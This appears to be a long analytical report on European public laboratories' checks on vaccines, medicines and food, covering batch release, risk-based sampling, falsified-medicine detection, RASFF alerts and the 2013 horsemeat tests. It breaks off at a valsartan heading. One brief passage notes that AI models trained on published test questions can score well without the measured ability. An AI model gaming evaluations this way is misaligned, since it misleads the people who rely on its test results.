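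By the end of July 2022 the laboratories had released more than 2,750 batches of COVID-19 vaccine. Some staff worked seven days a week, and laboratories postponed less urgent work. The network had a plan in case a laboratory had to stop work, but never needed it. Milne and colleagues add that the release of other vaccines and blood products continued at its usual speed and volume.

The emergency arrangements have since ended. From 1 February 2024 the COVID-19 guidelines became regular ones, according to EDQM's *Human OCABR Guidelines*.

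### Whether the check is worth the trouble

A manufacturer has grounds to object to batch release because it has already tested the batch, it has to teach its methods to a public laboratory, and the laboratory almost always confirms its results.

The complaint about delay is weak for routine batches, because testing in parallel removes most of the wait. It is stronger for new products, since Sciensano concedes that transferring the methods for a complex vaccine can take up to two years. A company that contacts an OMCL early can transfer its methods while regulators assess the vaccine. A company that starts late, or changes its test during the assessment, could have an authorised vaccine that it cannot yet sell. This probably affects small companies and newcomers most, because they are less likely to know the system.

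On duplication, the European rule is better for companies than the likely alternative, in which each country would run its own check. Repeated checks use up doses and can reject good vaccine. Suppose a laboratory wrongly fails 2% of good batches. If five countries each tested the same good batch independently, the chance of at least one wrong failure would be:

1 − 0.98⁵ = about 10%

Manufacturers often divide a batch among several countries. Outside Europe, more than one country may test it, because no law obliges countries to recognise each other's checks. The World Health Organization runs a network of national control laboratories to encourage them to rely on each other's work. The European network also has agreements to exchange confidential information with authorities in Canada, Australia and Britain, but these do not require anyone to accept a certificate. Voluntary reliance can still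 be widespread. More than half of the COVID-19 batches that European OMCLs released went to countries outside the European Economic Area, many with European certificates.

The low number of refusals is the most serious objection. If public laboratories refuse so few batches, governments could spend the money elsewhere.

Testing every batch is useful partly because batches are large, so refusing one can keep millions of poor doses off the market. It also lets an OMCL compare each batch with the ones before it. Suppose a vaccine's potency must be at least 80% of the reference preparation's, and five successive batches measure 104%, 101%, 97%, 93% and 90%. All five pass, but the laboratory would want to know what had changed. The manufacturer should notice the same trend in its own results. If the manufacturer's figures stay near 100% while the OMCL's fall, one of them probably has a faulty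 test or reference standard, which neither could have discovered alone.

Keitel writes in *Independent control contributes to ensuring vaccine quality* that OMCLs regularly find such problems, which manufacturers and regulators then correct. She gives no figures, and she wrote as director of the EDQM, which coordinates the system. Her argument that hands-on testing gives governments expertise independent of manufacturers is easier to accept, because a laboratory that only read protocols would gradually lose the ability to spot errors in them.

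Testing every batch plausibly deters careless manufacturing, but the effect is hard to measure. A company that knows an outsider will test each batch has a reason to be careful, and if this deterrence works, few batches will be refused. Refusals would also be rare if manufacturing were excellent anyway, or if laboratories missed bad batches. Outsiders cannot rule out missed batches while the results stay confidential. The network could check for them by occasionally sending an OMCL a deliberately weakened batch among its normal samples.

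Manufacturers also choose which vials to send, which weakens deterrence because a dishonest company could pick good ones. In food control, an inspector normally takes the sample, which is safer. For vaccines, the main protection is that any member state can later test vials from the market.

A cheaper system would review every protocol but test only some batches. The World Health Organization accepts protocol review as the minimum, and European authorities already use it without testing for some veterinary vaccines. Testing only some batches seems reasonable for a product with a long record of steady results, as long as the laboratory tests often enough to maintain its skills. The uneven COVID-19 batch shows why this would be a poor choice for a new product.

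### Letting the company choose its laboratory

The manufacturer normally chooses which OMCL checks its batches, and Sciensano describes the choice as free. The exception is a vaccine batch sold in the country where it was made. If that country requires the check, its own OMCL normally carries it out, though the country may accept a check from elsewhere.

Because companies can choose their laboratory, they can pick one with the right equipment and enough staff, and build a working relationship with people who know the product. The laboratory has to agree to take on the work.

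Companies may favour laboratories that cause them little trouble. Some OMCLs charge for batch release, so a laboratory that refused too many batches might lose income as well as interesting work. This pressure could affect decisions even if nobody falsified a result. When a potency result falls just below the limit, a laboratory may have to decide whether to repeat the test or refuse the batch, and one that wanted to keep the company's business might be quicker to blame its own equipment and repeat the test.

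The agreed tests and the outside assessments that every OMCL must pass limit the damage. A company must also tell the national authority which laboratory it intends to use and report any change. It cannot submit a failed batch to another OMCL, but the rules on failed and withdrawn batches would not prevent it from sending its next batches to one.

The network could reduce this risk without giving up the advantages. It already advises companies to prepare two OMCLs for each product. If the EDQM, rather than the company, decided which of the two received each batch, neither laboratory could attract more work by being lenient. The EDQM could also compare the two laboratories' results over time, since its database holds the outcome of every batch. A company would lose some control over its schedule, and the EDQM would need a way to reassign batches when one laboratory was full, but these drawbacks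 seem small given that every other country has to accept the certificate.

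## Sampling medicines already on the market and finding falsified ones

Most medicines do not go through official batch release. Public laboratories test only a small share of these, and only after they go on sale. In a typical year, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) arranges tests on 50 to 60 medicines with an EU-wide authorisation, according to EMA's *Sampling and testing*. Because so few are tested, the choice of which medicines to test matters nearly as much as the quality of the analysis.

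### How the EU-wide programme works

EMA is responsible for the programme, and the EDQM runs it under a June 1999 contract described in EDQM's *CAP Sampling & Testing Programme*. At first, a medicine went on the list for testing three years after its authorisation. This rule did not last because, according to EMA's *20 years of Sampling and Testing of Centrally Authorised Products*, the number of authorised medicines kept growing while the programme's resources stayed about the same, and the agency's scientific committees wanted to test some medicines again.

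Since 2009 EMA has ranked medicines by risk. A medicine ranks higher if a small error in the dose could harm the patient, if it breaks down easily, if it is hard to make, or if inspectors or earlier tests have found problems. EMA, the EDQM and an advisory group of OMCLs agree on the list a year ahead, and EMA's committees for human and veterinary medicines normally approve the testing plan in February.

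The experts who led the assessment of a medicine recommend which tests to run. They know its weak points better than almost anyone outside the company, but a risk they overlooked then could easily be missing from the test plan too.

The EDQM then chooses the countries, usually three, that will supply samples. It considers their climate and sales of the medicine, and tries to share the work equally. Inspectors in each country collect packs from a single batch, so the laboratories normally test three batches. The inspectors should take samples as close to the patient as they can, preferably at a pharmacy, but most samples come from wholesalers or company warehouses, partly because the laboratories need more packs than a pharmacy may have. Such samples cannot reveal damage from bad storage later in the supply chain.

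The company supplies its approved methods, reference materials and a control sample from one batch. An ordinary chemical medicine goes to one OMCL, which has 40 working days to test it. Most biological medicines go to two OMCLs, which have 65 working days, because the methods are more complex and the results vary more.

OMCLs volunteer for this work, and their contributions differ greatly. From 1998 to 2017, German laboratories carried out 150 tests of finished products in the regular programme, French ones 142 and the Cypriot laboratory 16. (EMA counts each strength of a medicine as a separate test.)

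Testing capacity is most limited for biological medicines. In its 20-year review, EMA complained that the programme tested too few of them, usually 15 to 20 a year, and that this number had not grown since 1999 although many more were on the market. The 2023 list had only 17 for human use. 許 and colleagues report that, at the network's 2024 meeting, the French OMCL suggested sending each biological medicine to one laboratory instead of two. That would free capacity for more products, but the network would lose its best check on whether an odd result comes from the medicine or the laboratory.

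When the tests are finished, the EDQM reports to EMA, which decides what to do. The report classifies each outcome as fully compliant, raising issues for the experts to discuss, or out of specification. The issues for discussion often concern the company's method or paperwork. Up to 2017, testers raised technical or regulatory issues on 9% of the parameters they tested in chemical medicines for people and 18% in biological ones.

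Recalls are rare. Between 1998 and 2017, the programme's 778 product tests, including repeats, led to four. In 2017 OMCLs found too much of an unknown impurity in a generic version of zoledronic acid, a medicine for bone disease. The follow-up revealed cross-contamination at the factory, which affected several other products.

That result came from a campaign in which laboratories tested all the generic versions of a medicine with one common protocol. Another such campaign led to a recall in the same year. Generics made up only 64 of the 778 product tests but accounted for two of the four recalls. Two recalls are too few to support a firm conclusion, but testing competing products side by side makes it easier to spot one that differs from all the others, even before anyone knows why.

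### A shared database for medicines authorised country by country

A company can sell a medicine in several countries without an EU-wide authorisation. For many medicines, especially generics, one country leads the assessment, the others rely on it, and each country then grants its own national authorisation.

The network set up a shared database for planning, sampling and reporting in 2007 to avoid duplicate tests of these medicines. Only OMCLs and health authorities have access to it. An OMCL can check whether another laboratory has tested a product or plans to. By the end of 2023 the database held more than 17,800 records from 37 OMCLs, according to the EDQM. It also held about 2,200 risk assessments with recommended tests, so a laboratory can use another country's knowledge of a product when planning its own tests.

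The scheme has grown steadily. OMCLs entered 996 test reports in 2015, 23% more than in 2013, according to PharmTech's *OMCL Network Met Market Demand in Europe During 2015* (2016). In 2023 they completed about 1,300 projects, 15% of them on veterinary medicines. This is far more than under the EU-wide programme, probably because each laboratory mostly fits the work into its national plan and nobody has to organise sampling in three countries.

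The network also runs studies in which many laboratories test one kind of medicine at the same time. In the first, in 1996, 32 OMCLs tested 174 samples of oral amoxicillin, a common antibiotic. Nine samples failed on content and 36 on impurities. The network had completed or started 64 such studies by May 2024. In a more recent one, on the cancer medicine lenalidomide, the Danish Medicines Agency tested 29 finished products and 23 samples of the active ingredient, and all complied. The companies sent these samples directly to the agency and, as in batch release, could choose which ones to send.

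### What a clean result proves

The regular EU-wide list for 2023 had 45 items: 38 medicines for people, six for animals and one active ingredient. Across this list and the smaller programmes on generics and other groups, the EDQM knew of one product with an out-of-specification result by the end of the year. In the scheme for nationally authorised medicines, 3.4% of projects had at least one such result, or about 44 of 1,300.

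Forty-five tests cannot rule out a fairly high failure rate, even if every one is clean. If a share *p* of all medicines would fail, the chance that 45 medicines drawn at random all pass is (1 − *p*)⁴⁵. Statisticians usually ask how large *p* could be before such luck becomes unlikely, meaning a chance below 5%:

(1 − *p*)⁴⁵ = 0.05, which gives *p* = 6.4%

If all 45 tests had passed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 6.7%, by the common shortcut of dividing three by the number of tests. With one failure among the 45, the limit rises to about 10%. Showing that the rate was below 1% would take about 300 tests without a failure, or six years of testing 50 medicines a year.

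With 1,300 projects, the national scheme allows a much better estimate. If those projects were a random sample, the true rate would probably lie between 2.4% and 4.4%.

They are not a random sample, though, and neither are the medicines on EMA's list. In an imaginary market of 1,000 medicines, the risk model marks 100 as high-risk, and eight of these are faulty. Nine of the other 900 are also faulty, so the true failure rate is 17 in 1,000, or 1.7%.

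| Choice of 45 medicines | Faulty medicines found, on average | Failure rate observed |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0.8 | 1.7% |
| Only from the 100 high-risk ones | 3.6 | 8% |

Risk-based selection finds four to five times as many faults here, so it is the right choice for an authority that wants to remove bad medicines. But the 8% is a very poor estimate of the rate for the whole market.

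Clean results are also harder to interpret. If all 45 high-risk medicines pass, the limit of 6.7% applies to the high-risk group. It applies to the other 900 only if they are safer, which is an assumption built into the model. A model based on past complaints and inspections will tend to give a low score to a hazard that nobody has noticed yet. The old three-year rule was better in this respect because it eventually covered every medicine, so its results provided evidence about all of them.

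One remedy is to pick a few medicines at random each year. If EMA picked ten of its 50 this way, it would have 50 random results after five years. Even if none failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would only drop to 6%. The national scheme would gain more, because a tenth of its projects is 130 a year. One year without a failure would give it a limit of about 2.3%.

The result for each medicine is also uncertain. If one batch in ten is faulty, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that all three sampled batches are good. Testing three batches is therefore a reasonable way to find a fault in the product's design or usual manufacturing, but a poor way to find an occasional bad batch.

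Authorities also rely on companies, which must report quality defects themselves. According to EMA's *Inspections and compliance*, the agency received 553 notifications of suspected defects in 2025, the highest number in recent years, and confirmed 167. Companies recalled batches of 11 medicines with EU-wide authorisation. None of the defects was in the most serious class. Nine to 11 recalls a year have been normal since 2021, so the testing programme, which led to four in two decades, is clearly a minor source of them. It is more useful for catching defects that a company did not notice or did not report.

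### Looking for falsified medicines

A falsified medicine has a false identity, source or history. It may be a copy of a well-known brand, or a genuine pack with a false expiry date. Laboratories also look for other illegal products, such as a "herbal" supplement that contains a prescription drug.

Ordinary market sampling is unlikely to find falsified medicines. If one pack in 10,000 were falsified, inspectors who collected 300 packs at random would have about a 3% chance of finding one. Laboratories therefore look where falsifiers have an opportunity to get their products onto the market, or test what customs officers, police and patients bring them.

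Falsified medicines could enter the market through parallel distribution, in which an independent company buys a medicine in one EU country and sells it in another. EMA received 2,926 first notifications of such trade in 2025. Since 2019 it has had a separate programme that randomly samples these medicines, mainly to check whether they are authentic. The programme tested three products in 2023, too few to show much about the trade as a whole. Denmark sampled eight products in 2025 and found that the safety seals on two, both from the same distributor, came off without leaving a trace. Nothing suggests that anyone had tampered with these two products, but the seals would not have revealed it.

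Suspect samples are a very different kind of work. Four of the six suspected illegal products that the Danish OMCL tested in 2025 contained undeclared drugs. (The number it receives has fallen considerably in recent years.)

A suspect product has no approved file for the chemist to follow, and its label may be false. The network has had written guidance for such cases since 2007 and last revised it in April 2025. 許 and colleagues describe the guidance's decision tree, in which the laboratory first checks whether the label names an active ingredient and whether the product looks like a medicine or a food supplement. The laboratory also collects what is known about where the sample came from. The results may be used in court, so the analysis has to withstand questioning by a defence lawyer as well as by another chemist.

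The usual instrument is a mass spectrometer, which measures the mass of a molecule relative to its electric charge. Denmark's new method for semaglutide, the active ingredient in the diabetes and weight-loss medicines Ozempic and Wegovy, shows how chemists reach a firm identification. Semaglutide is a large molecule, with a mass of about 4,114, and can pick up several charges. With three charges it appears at about 1,372, with four at 1,029 and with five at 824. The Danish Medicines Agency requires at least three such signals, each correct to within ten parts per million. The substance must also leave the chromatography column at the same time as a reference standard. If the laboratory has no standard, it reports the identity only as "most likely". The laboratory has used the method in two cases where the labelling was unknown, and found semaglutide in both.

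The EDQM's exercises with unlabelled samples check these skills, but the doxycycline tablets were a fairly easy test because nobody had tried to disguise the drug.

### Joint studies and customs laboratories

One country may see only a handful of suspect products a year, too few to show a pattern, so the network pools results by type of product. Its sixth such study, finished in 2023, covered substances people take to improve performance in sport. Fourteen OMCLs contributed more than 300 results. The most common substances were ibutamoren, which makes the body release growth hormone; ostarine, which imitates some effects of testosterone; and cardarine, which alters how muscles use energy.

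The seventh study covers nootropics, which people take to improve memory or concentration, and includes results from January 2020 to September 2024. An eighth study was due to collect results on illegally sold antibiotics until September 2025. The network chose antibiotics because of shortages in Europe and growing online sales, and asked laboratories to check the ingredient and dose against the label.

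These studies show which substances are in circulation, but not how common falsification is, because laboratories mostly receive samples that somebody already suspects.

Customs laboratories can test goods at the border, so they see part of the trade that OMCLs would otherwise miss. The OMCLs' working group on falsified medicines and the Customs Laboratories European Network invite each other to join studies and conferences. Norway has gone further, and its OMCL, with 22 staff, shares a laboratory in Oslo with nine people from customs, according to 鄧 and 侯. Sharing space seems a cheap way to get samples quickly to people who know medicines, at least in a small country.

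### When the falsifier knows the test

Testing a medicine against its approved limits detects only the problems those limits cover. After contaminated syrups killed at least 200 children abroad, one OMCL checked 13 liquid medicines on its own market. It found ethylene glycol in seven, at levels slightly above international guidance in two of them. The approved specification for the finished medicines did not mention ethylene glycol, so the laboratory had found a possible hazard but no clear breach of its limits. The outcome was still open when the laboratory presented the case to the network in 2024.

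Falsifiers can deliberately look for gaps in the standard tests. Pharmacopoeia methods are public because honest manufacturers need them, so a falsifier can read which property each test measures and choose a cheap material with the same property. This happened with heparin, a blood thinner made from pig intestines. In 2008 investigators discovered that batches from China contained oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, a cheaper substance that passed for heparin in the standard tests of the time. Laboratories identified it using other techniques, but only after patients had fallen ill.

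A falsifier can also alter the drug molecule. Taiwan's laboratory found chloropretadalafil, a chemical relative of the erectile dysfunction drug tadalafil, in a product sold as candy. Screening methods often compare a sample with a library of known substances, and a slightly altered molecule may not match any of them because its mass is different. A chemist might still notice it by looking through all the signals, but this takes much longer than a routine search.

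The simplest trick is to use the right amount of the right active ingredient and save money on everything else. Such a tablet would pass the tests for identity and content, but it might dissolve poorly or contain bacteria. This supports the antibiotics study's advice to run at least one further test, such as measuring how fast the tablet breaks up.

Fingerprinting is harder to evade. The laboratory collects batches of the active ingredient from several manufacturers, examines each with magnetic resonance and X-rays, and tests it for traces of solvents. A computer combines the measurements and groups the batches by similarity. Batches from one manufacturer usually end up close together, so a sample labelled as that manufacturer's is suspect if it falls in another group. To pass, a falsifier would have to copy the manufacturing process as well as the molecule, or buy the ingredient from the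 genuine supplier. The method can raise false alarms, since poor storage or a move to a new factory may change a genuine batch's measurements.

For antibody medicines, the network advises laboratories to save money by examining the pack and the basic chemistry first, and testing the effect on living cells only if doubts remain. Cell tests are expensive, and their reagents can be hard to get. A German OMCL that developed a cell test for a group of cancer antibodies had to compare seven products from five manufacturers, each with its own procedure, before settling on a common method.

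This suggests that a public laboratory should keep two sets of tests. Companies need to know the first set in advance so they can meet the limits and dispute a wrong result. The second set should change from time to time, and nobody outside the authorities should know which test comes next. AI evaluators need this division even more, because a developer can train a model on published test questions, sometimes unintentionally, and the model will then score well without having the ability the test was meant to measure.

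## Food alerts and the joint DNA tests after the 2013 horsemeat fraud

Food often reaches several countries within days, so an authority that finds a dangerous product has to warn the others quickly. In Europe, they do this through the Rapid Alert System for Food and Feed (RASFF), which connects the food authorities of the EU and the European Economic Area with the European Commission. RASFF handles risks to health, but when horsemeat turned up in products labelled as beef in 2013, the problem was mainly fraud, and governments had to organise a joint test campaign to find out how far the fraud had spread.

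### How an alert travels

Only public authorities can send a notification. A company that finds a problem in its own checks reports it to its national authority, which decides whether to warn other countries. The warning goes through the country's single contact point, which attaches evidence such as laboratory reports and lists of the companies that received the product, according to the European Commission's *About the notifications*.

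The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/1715* (2019) defines the classes of notification by how serious the risk is and where the product has gone.

| Class | When an authority uses it |
|---|---|
| Alert | The risk is serious, and another country has to act quickly or may have to |
| Information for follow-up | No other country has to act quickly, but the product is or may be on sale elsewhere |
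| Information for attention | The product is only in the notifying country, never reached the market or has left it |
| Border rejection | Officials have turned away a consignment because of a risk |
| News | The source is informal, the information is unverified or nobody has identified the product yet |

Only alerts have fixed deadlines. The contact point must send one within 48 hours of learning of the risk, and the Commission then has 24 hours to check it and pass it on. Even if everyone meets the deadlines, other countries may hear of a serious risk three days after the first contact point did. Authorities must not hold back an alert because some details are missing. Each contact point keeps an officer on duty day and night, and anyone who sends an alert outside the Commission's office hours must also telephone.

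The Commission checks that the notification is complete, that the other contact points will understand the language, and that RASFF covers the risk. It also looks for earlier notifications about the same company, hazard or country of origin. It does not repeat the analysis, so the other countries rely on the first country's laboratory.

Each country then finds out whether the product is on its own market. If it takes action, it must immediately send the network a detailed follow-up. It can also ask another country for information, such as where a factory sent the rest of a batch. The standard deadline for a reply is ten days, but the requesting country can shorten it, according to the European Commission's *Downstream distribution of iRASFF notifications* (2022).

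The public sees much less. The Commission may publish a summary giving the product, hazard, country of origin, countries that received the product and measures taken. The regulation's list of summary contents omits the brand and manufacturer because lawmakers wanted to balance public information against harm to businesses. A parent who reads about contaminated infant formula in a RASFF summary would still need a national recall notice to know which tin to throw away.

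### A toxin in infant formula

In late November 2025, Nestlé ran routine checks after installing new equipment at its factory in Nunspeet, in the Netherlands, and found traces of cereulide, a heat-resistant toxin produced by the bacterium *Bacillus cereus*. The European Commission's *2025 Annual Report Alert & Cooperation Network* (2026) describes what followed.

Nestlé stopped production and ran more tests. On 10 December it formally notified the Dutch authorities and the Commission, and the case entered RASFF. The company began recalling several brands that month as a precaution. In January investigators identified the likely source as arachidonic acid oil, an ingredient of infant formula, from a supplier in China. Other manufacturers that had bought the oil from the same supplier then found cereulide in their own products. Germany, France and Ireland sent notifications in quick succession.

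On 28 January 2026 the Commission activated its network of crisis coordinators. In February the European Food Safety Authority set an acute reference dose, the amount an infant can take in over a short period without appreciable risk. On 24 February the Commission imposed emergency checks on arachidonic acid oil from China. By then the incident had affected more than 60 countries.

At least ten days passed between Nestlé's first finding and its formal notification. The 48-hour deadline does not cover that time, because it starts only when somebody reports the risk to a contact point. Part of the delay may have been reasonable, since a company has to confirm a trace result before it recalls baby food. But an alert system can be only as fast as the first person to report a problem, and in this case that was the manufacturer. (A network of AI testing bodies would depend on developers in the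 same way for faults that only the developer had noticed.)

The network was more useful for tracing the source. Each manufacturer knew about its own products, while the authorities could compare notifications from several countries and look for a common supplier. The Commission tried out TraceMap, a tool for finding such links sooner, during this incident and has since launched it.

The Commission cites the case as evidence that RASFF works, although it runs the system and wrote the report. There were no confirmed cases of severe illness, but the Commission explains that formula contains very little of the oil, so infants' exposure was low. The good outcome is therefore weak evidence that the response would have been fast enough for a more dangerous contaminant.

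### More notifications, unevenly spread

RASFF is part of the Alert and Cooperation Network, through which authorities also report fraud and breaches of food, plant and animal rules that pose no risk to health. The network exchanged 10,490 notifications in 2025, 11% more than in 2024. Much of the growth seems to come from two new networks, for animal welfare and for pets, which together accounted for 1,523 notifications. RASFF notifications rose by only 2%. There were 5,250 in 2024, according to Food Safety News' *Europe records rise in food safety alerts* (2025), so the 2025 total was probably about 5,350. Alerts rose by 14% and overtook border rejections as the most common class of notification.

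These totals are a poor guide to where food is dangerous. Germany, the Netherlands and Belgium send the most notifications, but all three have large ports and many imports to check. Bulgaria ranks second for fruit and vegetables, ahead of France, and it borders Türkiye, the most frequently reported source of these products. A country that tested very little would also report very little, so its low total could be mistaken for a sign of safe food.

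Changes in classification can also distort the figures. The Commission counted 1,755 notifications in 2025 that might involve deliberate deception, 47% fewer than in 2024. One reason is that it no longer automatically treats pesticide residues on imports as suspected fraud, since the pesticide may be legal where the crop grew. That implies about 3,300 notifications in 2024, but Food Safety News reported almost 550 notifications of suspected fraud for that year. The two counts evidently use different definitions, so neither is a good measure of how common fraud is.

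Follow-up is another weak point, because the system automatically closes a notification if a country does not answer the last request about it within six months. A closed notification may therefore leave questions unanswered, such as where the rest of a batch went. The annual totals do not show how often this happens.

### Horse DNA in Irish burgers

The horsemeat case began with a small labelling survey, in which the Food Safety Authority of Ireland tested 27 beef burger products for cattle, pig and horse DNA. Its laboratory used PCR, which can detect very small amounts of DNA. Ten products contained horse DNA, and none of the ten listed horse on the label (FSAI, 2013). *FSA investigation into horse DNA found in some burgers* (Food Law News, 2013) reports that 23 of the 27 contained pig DNA.

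Nine of the ten products contained very little horse DNA. In the tenth, a burger from the supermarket chain Tesco, horsemeat amounted to about 29% of the beef content (FoodBev, which also lists the factories and other shops). The Irish agriculture department received the results on 14 January 2013, according to a minister's written answer (Oireachtas, *Food Labelling*, 2013), and the food authority announced them the next day.

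At first, accidental contamination seemed a plausible explanation for most of the results. The burgers came from three factories that did not handle horsemeat, and FoodIngredientsFirst's *Food safety authorities update on meat product authenticity scandal* described the traces as a sign of cross-contamination somewhere in the supply chain. Companies quickly withdrew the burgers, although the findings did not legally require them to.

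More cases emerged in Britain in early February, and the affair spread to France. French authorities accused the meat processor Spanghero of knowingly selling horsemeat as beef to suppliers of frozen meals. They suspended its operations and later let it resume some of them, according to Meat+Poultry's *EU releases horse meat test results*. Spanghero denied wrongdoing. French retailers withdrew whole ranges of ready meals, The Local reported.

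By then no single country could tell how large the problem was, because meat from one supplier could end up in products sold in many countries. The EU's health commissioner, Tonio Borg, announced a joint test plan on 13 February. The member states endorsed it at an extraordinary meeting two days later (European Commission memo, 2013), and the Commission adopted it on 19 February, five weeks after the Irish announcement.

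### A test plan for 27 countries

The plan was a non-binding recommendation, but all 27 member states followed it. The European Commission's *Recomendación de la Comisión de 19 de febrero de 2013* (2013) sets out its two parts. In the first, inspectors took products sold as beef, mainly from shops, and laboratories tested them for horse DNA. The number of samples each country took depended on its population.

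| Countries | Minimum samples each, over one month |
|---|---|
| France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, United Kingdom | 150 |
| Ten medium-sized countries, such as Belgium and Sweden | 100 |
| Denmark, Finland, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Slovakia | 50 |
| Cyprus, Estonia, Luxembourg, Malta, Slovenia | 10 |

That makes 2,250 samples, which were supposed to represent the range of beef products on sale, unlike the medicines that authorities select by risk.

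The second part concerned phenylbutazone, or "bute", a painkiller that vets give to horses. EU law bans it in animals raised for food. If dealers were secretly selling horsemeat as beef, some might also have been sending treated horses to slaughter. Inspectors therefore sampled horsemeat at places such as slaughterhouses and border posts, taking one sample for every 50 tonnes and at least five in each country.

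Authorities had to report every positive result through RASFF at once. But in their summaries for the Commission, they had to describe the follow-up checks on a beef product only if it contained more than 1% horsemeat. This threshold kept attention on products where somebody had probably added horsemeat on purpose, since a badly cleaned machine can leave smaller traces.

The Commission also wanted laboratories to use similar methods, so it referred them to the EU reference laboratory for animal proteins in feed. No validated method existed for measuring horsemeat in beef products, and the recommendation only asked laboratories to prefer the reference laboratory's methods.

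The European Commission estimated the cost at €400 per test and offered to refund 75%, up to €300 per test, under its *Commission Implementing Decision of 19 February 2013* (2013). The total refund could not exceed €1,357,500, which was enough for 2,250 DNA tests and 2,275 phenylbutazone tests. Each country also had its own limit. Germany, for example, could claim for 150 DNA tests but carried out 878, so it paid the full cost of the other 728.

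### What the tests found

Authorities carried out far more tests than the plan required. The official figures come from the results page of the European Commission.

| Tests | Number | Positive | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse DNA, authorities, 2013 | 4,144 | 193 | 4.66% |
| Horse DNA, companies, 2013 | 7,951 | 110 | 1.38% |
| Phenylbutazone, authorities, 2013 | 3,115 | 16 | 0.51% |
| Horse DNA, authorities, 2014 | 2,622 | 16 | 0.61% |

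The results varied widely between countries. In France 47 of 353 DNA tests were positive, and in Greece 36 of 288. According to ESM (2013), Britain had no positives in 150 tests and Ireland none in 50, even though the affair had begun there. British and Irish retailers had already taken suspect products off the shelves by March, so the results from these two countries reflect the market after those withdrawals.

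The average of 4.66% is a poor estimate of how much European beef contained horse. Countries could test as many products as they liked above the minimum, so those that tested most influenced the average most. The figure also mixes traces with deliberate substitution, and the Commission did not say how many cases were of each kind, as Shine's *France tops EU DNA tests for horse meat in beef* points out. Companies found a much lower rate than the authorities did, perhaps because they tested different products or were less keen to test the ones they suspected.

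For phenylbutazone the average is even more misleading. Britain found 14 of the 16 positives in 836 tests and Ireland one in 840. The other 25 countries found one in about 1,440 tests between them. The EU had offered to help pay for only 55 such tests in Britain. At the British rate of 1.7%, the chance that 55 tests would all have been negative is:

(1 − 0.017)⁵⁵ = about 39%

A country that did only what the plan asked could easily have missed a problem of that size.

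The European Food Safety Authority and the European Medicines Agency judged the risk from the drug to be low. They estimated the chance that a consumer would be both exposed to the drug on a given day and susceptible to a rare blood disease it can cause at between two in a trillion and one in 100 million. Borg called the affair "a matter of food fraud and not food safety", according to Food Manufacture's *EC horsemeat tests reveal 5% horse DNA contamination* (2013).

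### The repeat in 2014

The Commission recommended a second round of DNA tests in spring 2014. It dropped the tests for phenylbutazone because the first round had shown no widespread problem with the drug. Norway, Iceland and Switzerland joined the EU countries in the second round.

The method was much stricter this time. Under the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 27 March 2014* (2014), each laboratory first screened its samples with a test of its choice that could detect horsemeat at 0.5% or more. A designated laboratory then repeated any positive result by PCR and confirmed it only at 1% or more. The amount of DNA that PCR measures does not translate directly into a weight of meat, so every designated laboratory had to calibrate its test with a control sample from the EU reference laboratory. EURL-AP's *Horse DNA detection method* lists the procedure that the reference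 laboratory issued for using this sample.

The positive rate fell from 4.66% to 0.61%, and the Commission concluded that the situation had improved significantly. That is probably true, but the change of method makes the size of the improvement uncertain. The 2013 recommendation set no minimum level of horse DNA for a positive result. If laboratories counted traces below 1% that year, some of the 193 positives would not have counted in 2014. For the rate above 1% to have stayed the same, only about 25 of the 193 could have exceeded that level, and the other 87% would have been traces. That is a high share, but nine of the ten Irish positives were also at very low levels. A fairer comparison would have needed the 2013 samples, or at least the amounts of horse DNA measured in them.

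### Why routine controls missed the fraud

Before 2013, food authorities mostly looked for things that make people ill, such as bacteria and residues. Horsemeat is safe to eat if the animal was healthy and untreated, so it could pass those tests. The label and paperwork listed it as beef, so they raised no suspicion either.

Nobody had much reason to look for horsemeat in burgers. The Irish Times' *Horse DNA found in third of burger products surveyed* quotes an official who said that eating horsemeat is not part of Irish culture "and therefore, we do not expect to find it in a burger". The survey found horse DNA because it was designed to check whether labels were accurate rather than whether the food was safe.

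The alert system had a similar gap because it covered only risks to health. After the scandal, the Commission and the member states set up a food fraud network with a contact point in each country. Its members share information when official checks suggest that somebody has broken food law for financial gain, according to a European Commission question-and-answer page. The British government ordered an inquiry, the Elliott Review, which also examined the public laboratories.

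Separate channels for reporting health risks and fraud caused trouble again in 2017, when authorities found the insecticide fipronil in eggs. Ministers agreed that September to bring the systems together, and the 2019 regulation created a common platform, iRASFF. A case that starts as a breach of the rules may turn out to be a health risk, or the reverse, and officials can now move it from one procedure to the other. Europol, the EU's police agency, is a member of the fraud network.

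Fraud notifications remain more confidential than health alerts. They describe the suspected practice, name the companies where possible and mention any police investigation. Only the Commission and the countries that send or receive a notification can read it. This protects investigations, but other countries may not know to look for the same fraud. To reduce this problem, the Commission publishes monthly overviews of suspected fraud for authorities and companies (*European Commission's Monthly reports on EU Agri-Food Fraud suspicions*).

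### What a joint campaign adds

A small country can learn very little from its own share of the tests, so Luxembourg's ten were useful mainly as part of the total. If 4.66% of beef products contained horse DNA, ten samples would have a 38% chance of including at least one positive. With 50 samples the chance is 91%, and with 150 it is 99.9%. Britain's 150 negative results are therefore good evidence that horse DNA was less common in its beef products that month than the European average.

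A joint campaign also makes countries easier to compare, because inspectors sample the same kinds of product in the same month and laboratories can use the same method, as they did in 2014.

Joint campaigns have since spread to other products. From mid-October to December 2025, customs and food authorities checked parcels of food supplements that Europeans had bought online. They looked for ingredients banned in the EU, and the campaign produced 134 notifications. Customs officers could stop the parcels, and the food authorities knew which ingredients were illegal.

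The campaigns are much less suited to catching a particular culprit. The 2013 tests showed that horse DNA was present in a product, but investigators still had to follow invoices and deliveries to find out who had put it there. The Commission also announced the plan up to two weeks before sampling had to begin, which gave dishonest suppliers time to clear their stock. Keeping the dates secret would have made the tests harder to evade but less reassuring to consumers, and reassuring them was one of the plan's aims.

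A joint campaign also would not have discovered the fraud. Twenty-seven governments could agree to test for horse only because one authority had already tested 27 burgers for it, though nobody expected to find any. A network that commits all its laboratory time to agreed programmes has none left for surveys like that. It would be sensible to let each member of a network, whether for food or AI models, spend a small part of its budget on testing its own hunches.

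## How the laboratories responded to contaminated valsartan in 2018

Valsartan, one of a group of medicines called sartans, treats high blood pressure and heart failure. In June 2018 European authorities learned that valsartan from a Chinese supplier, Zhejiang Huahai Pharmaceutical, contained N-nitrosodimethylamine (NDMA), which probably causes cancer in people. Patients had been taking the contaminated valsartan for up to six years. Routine controls had missed the NDMA because nobody expected it, as with the horsemeat in burgers.

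### From a process change to a recall

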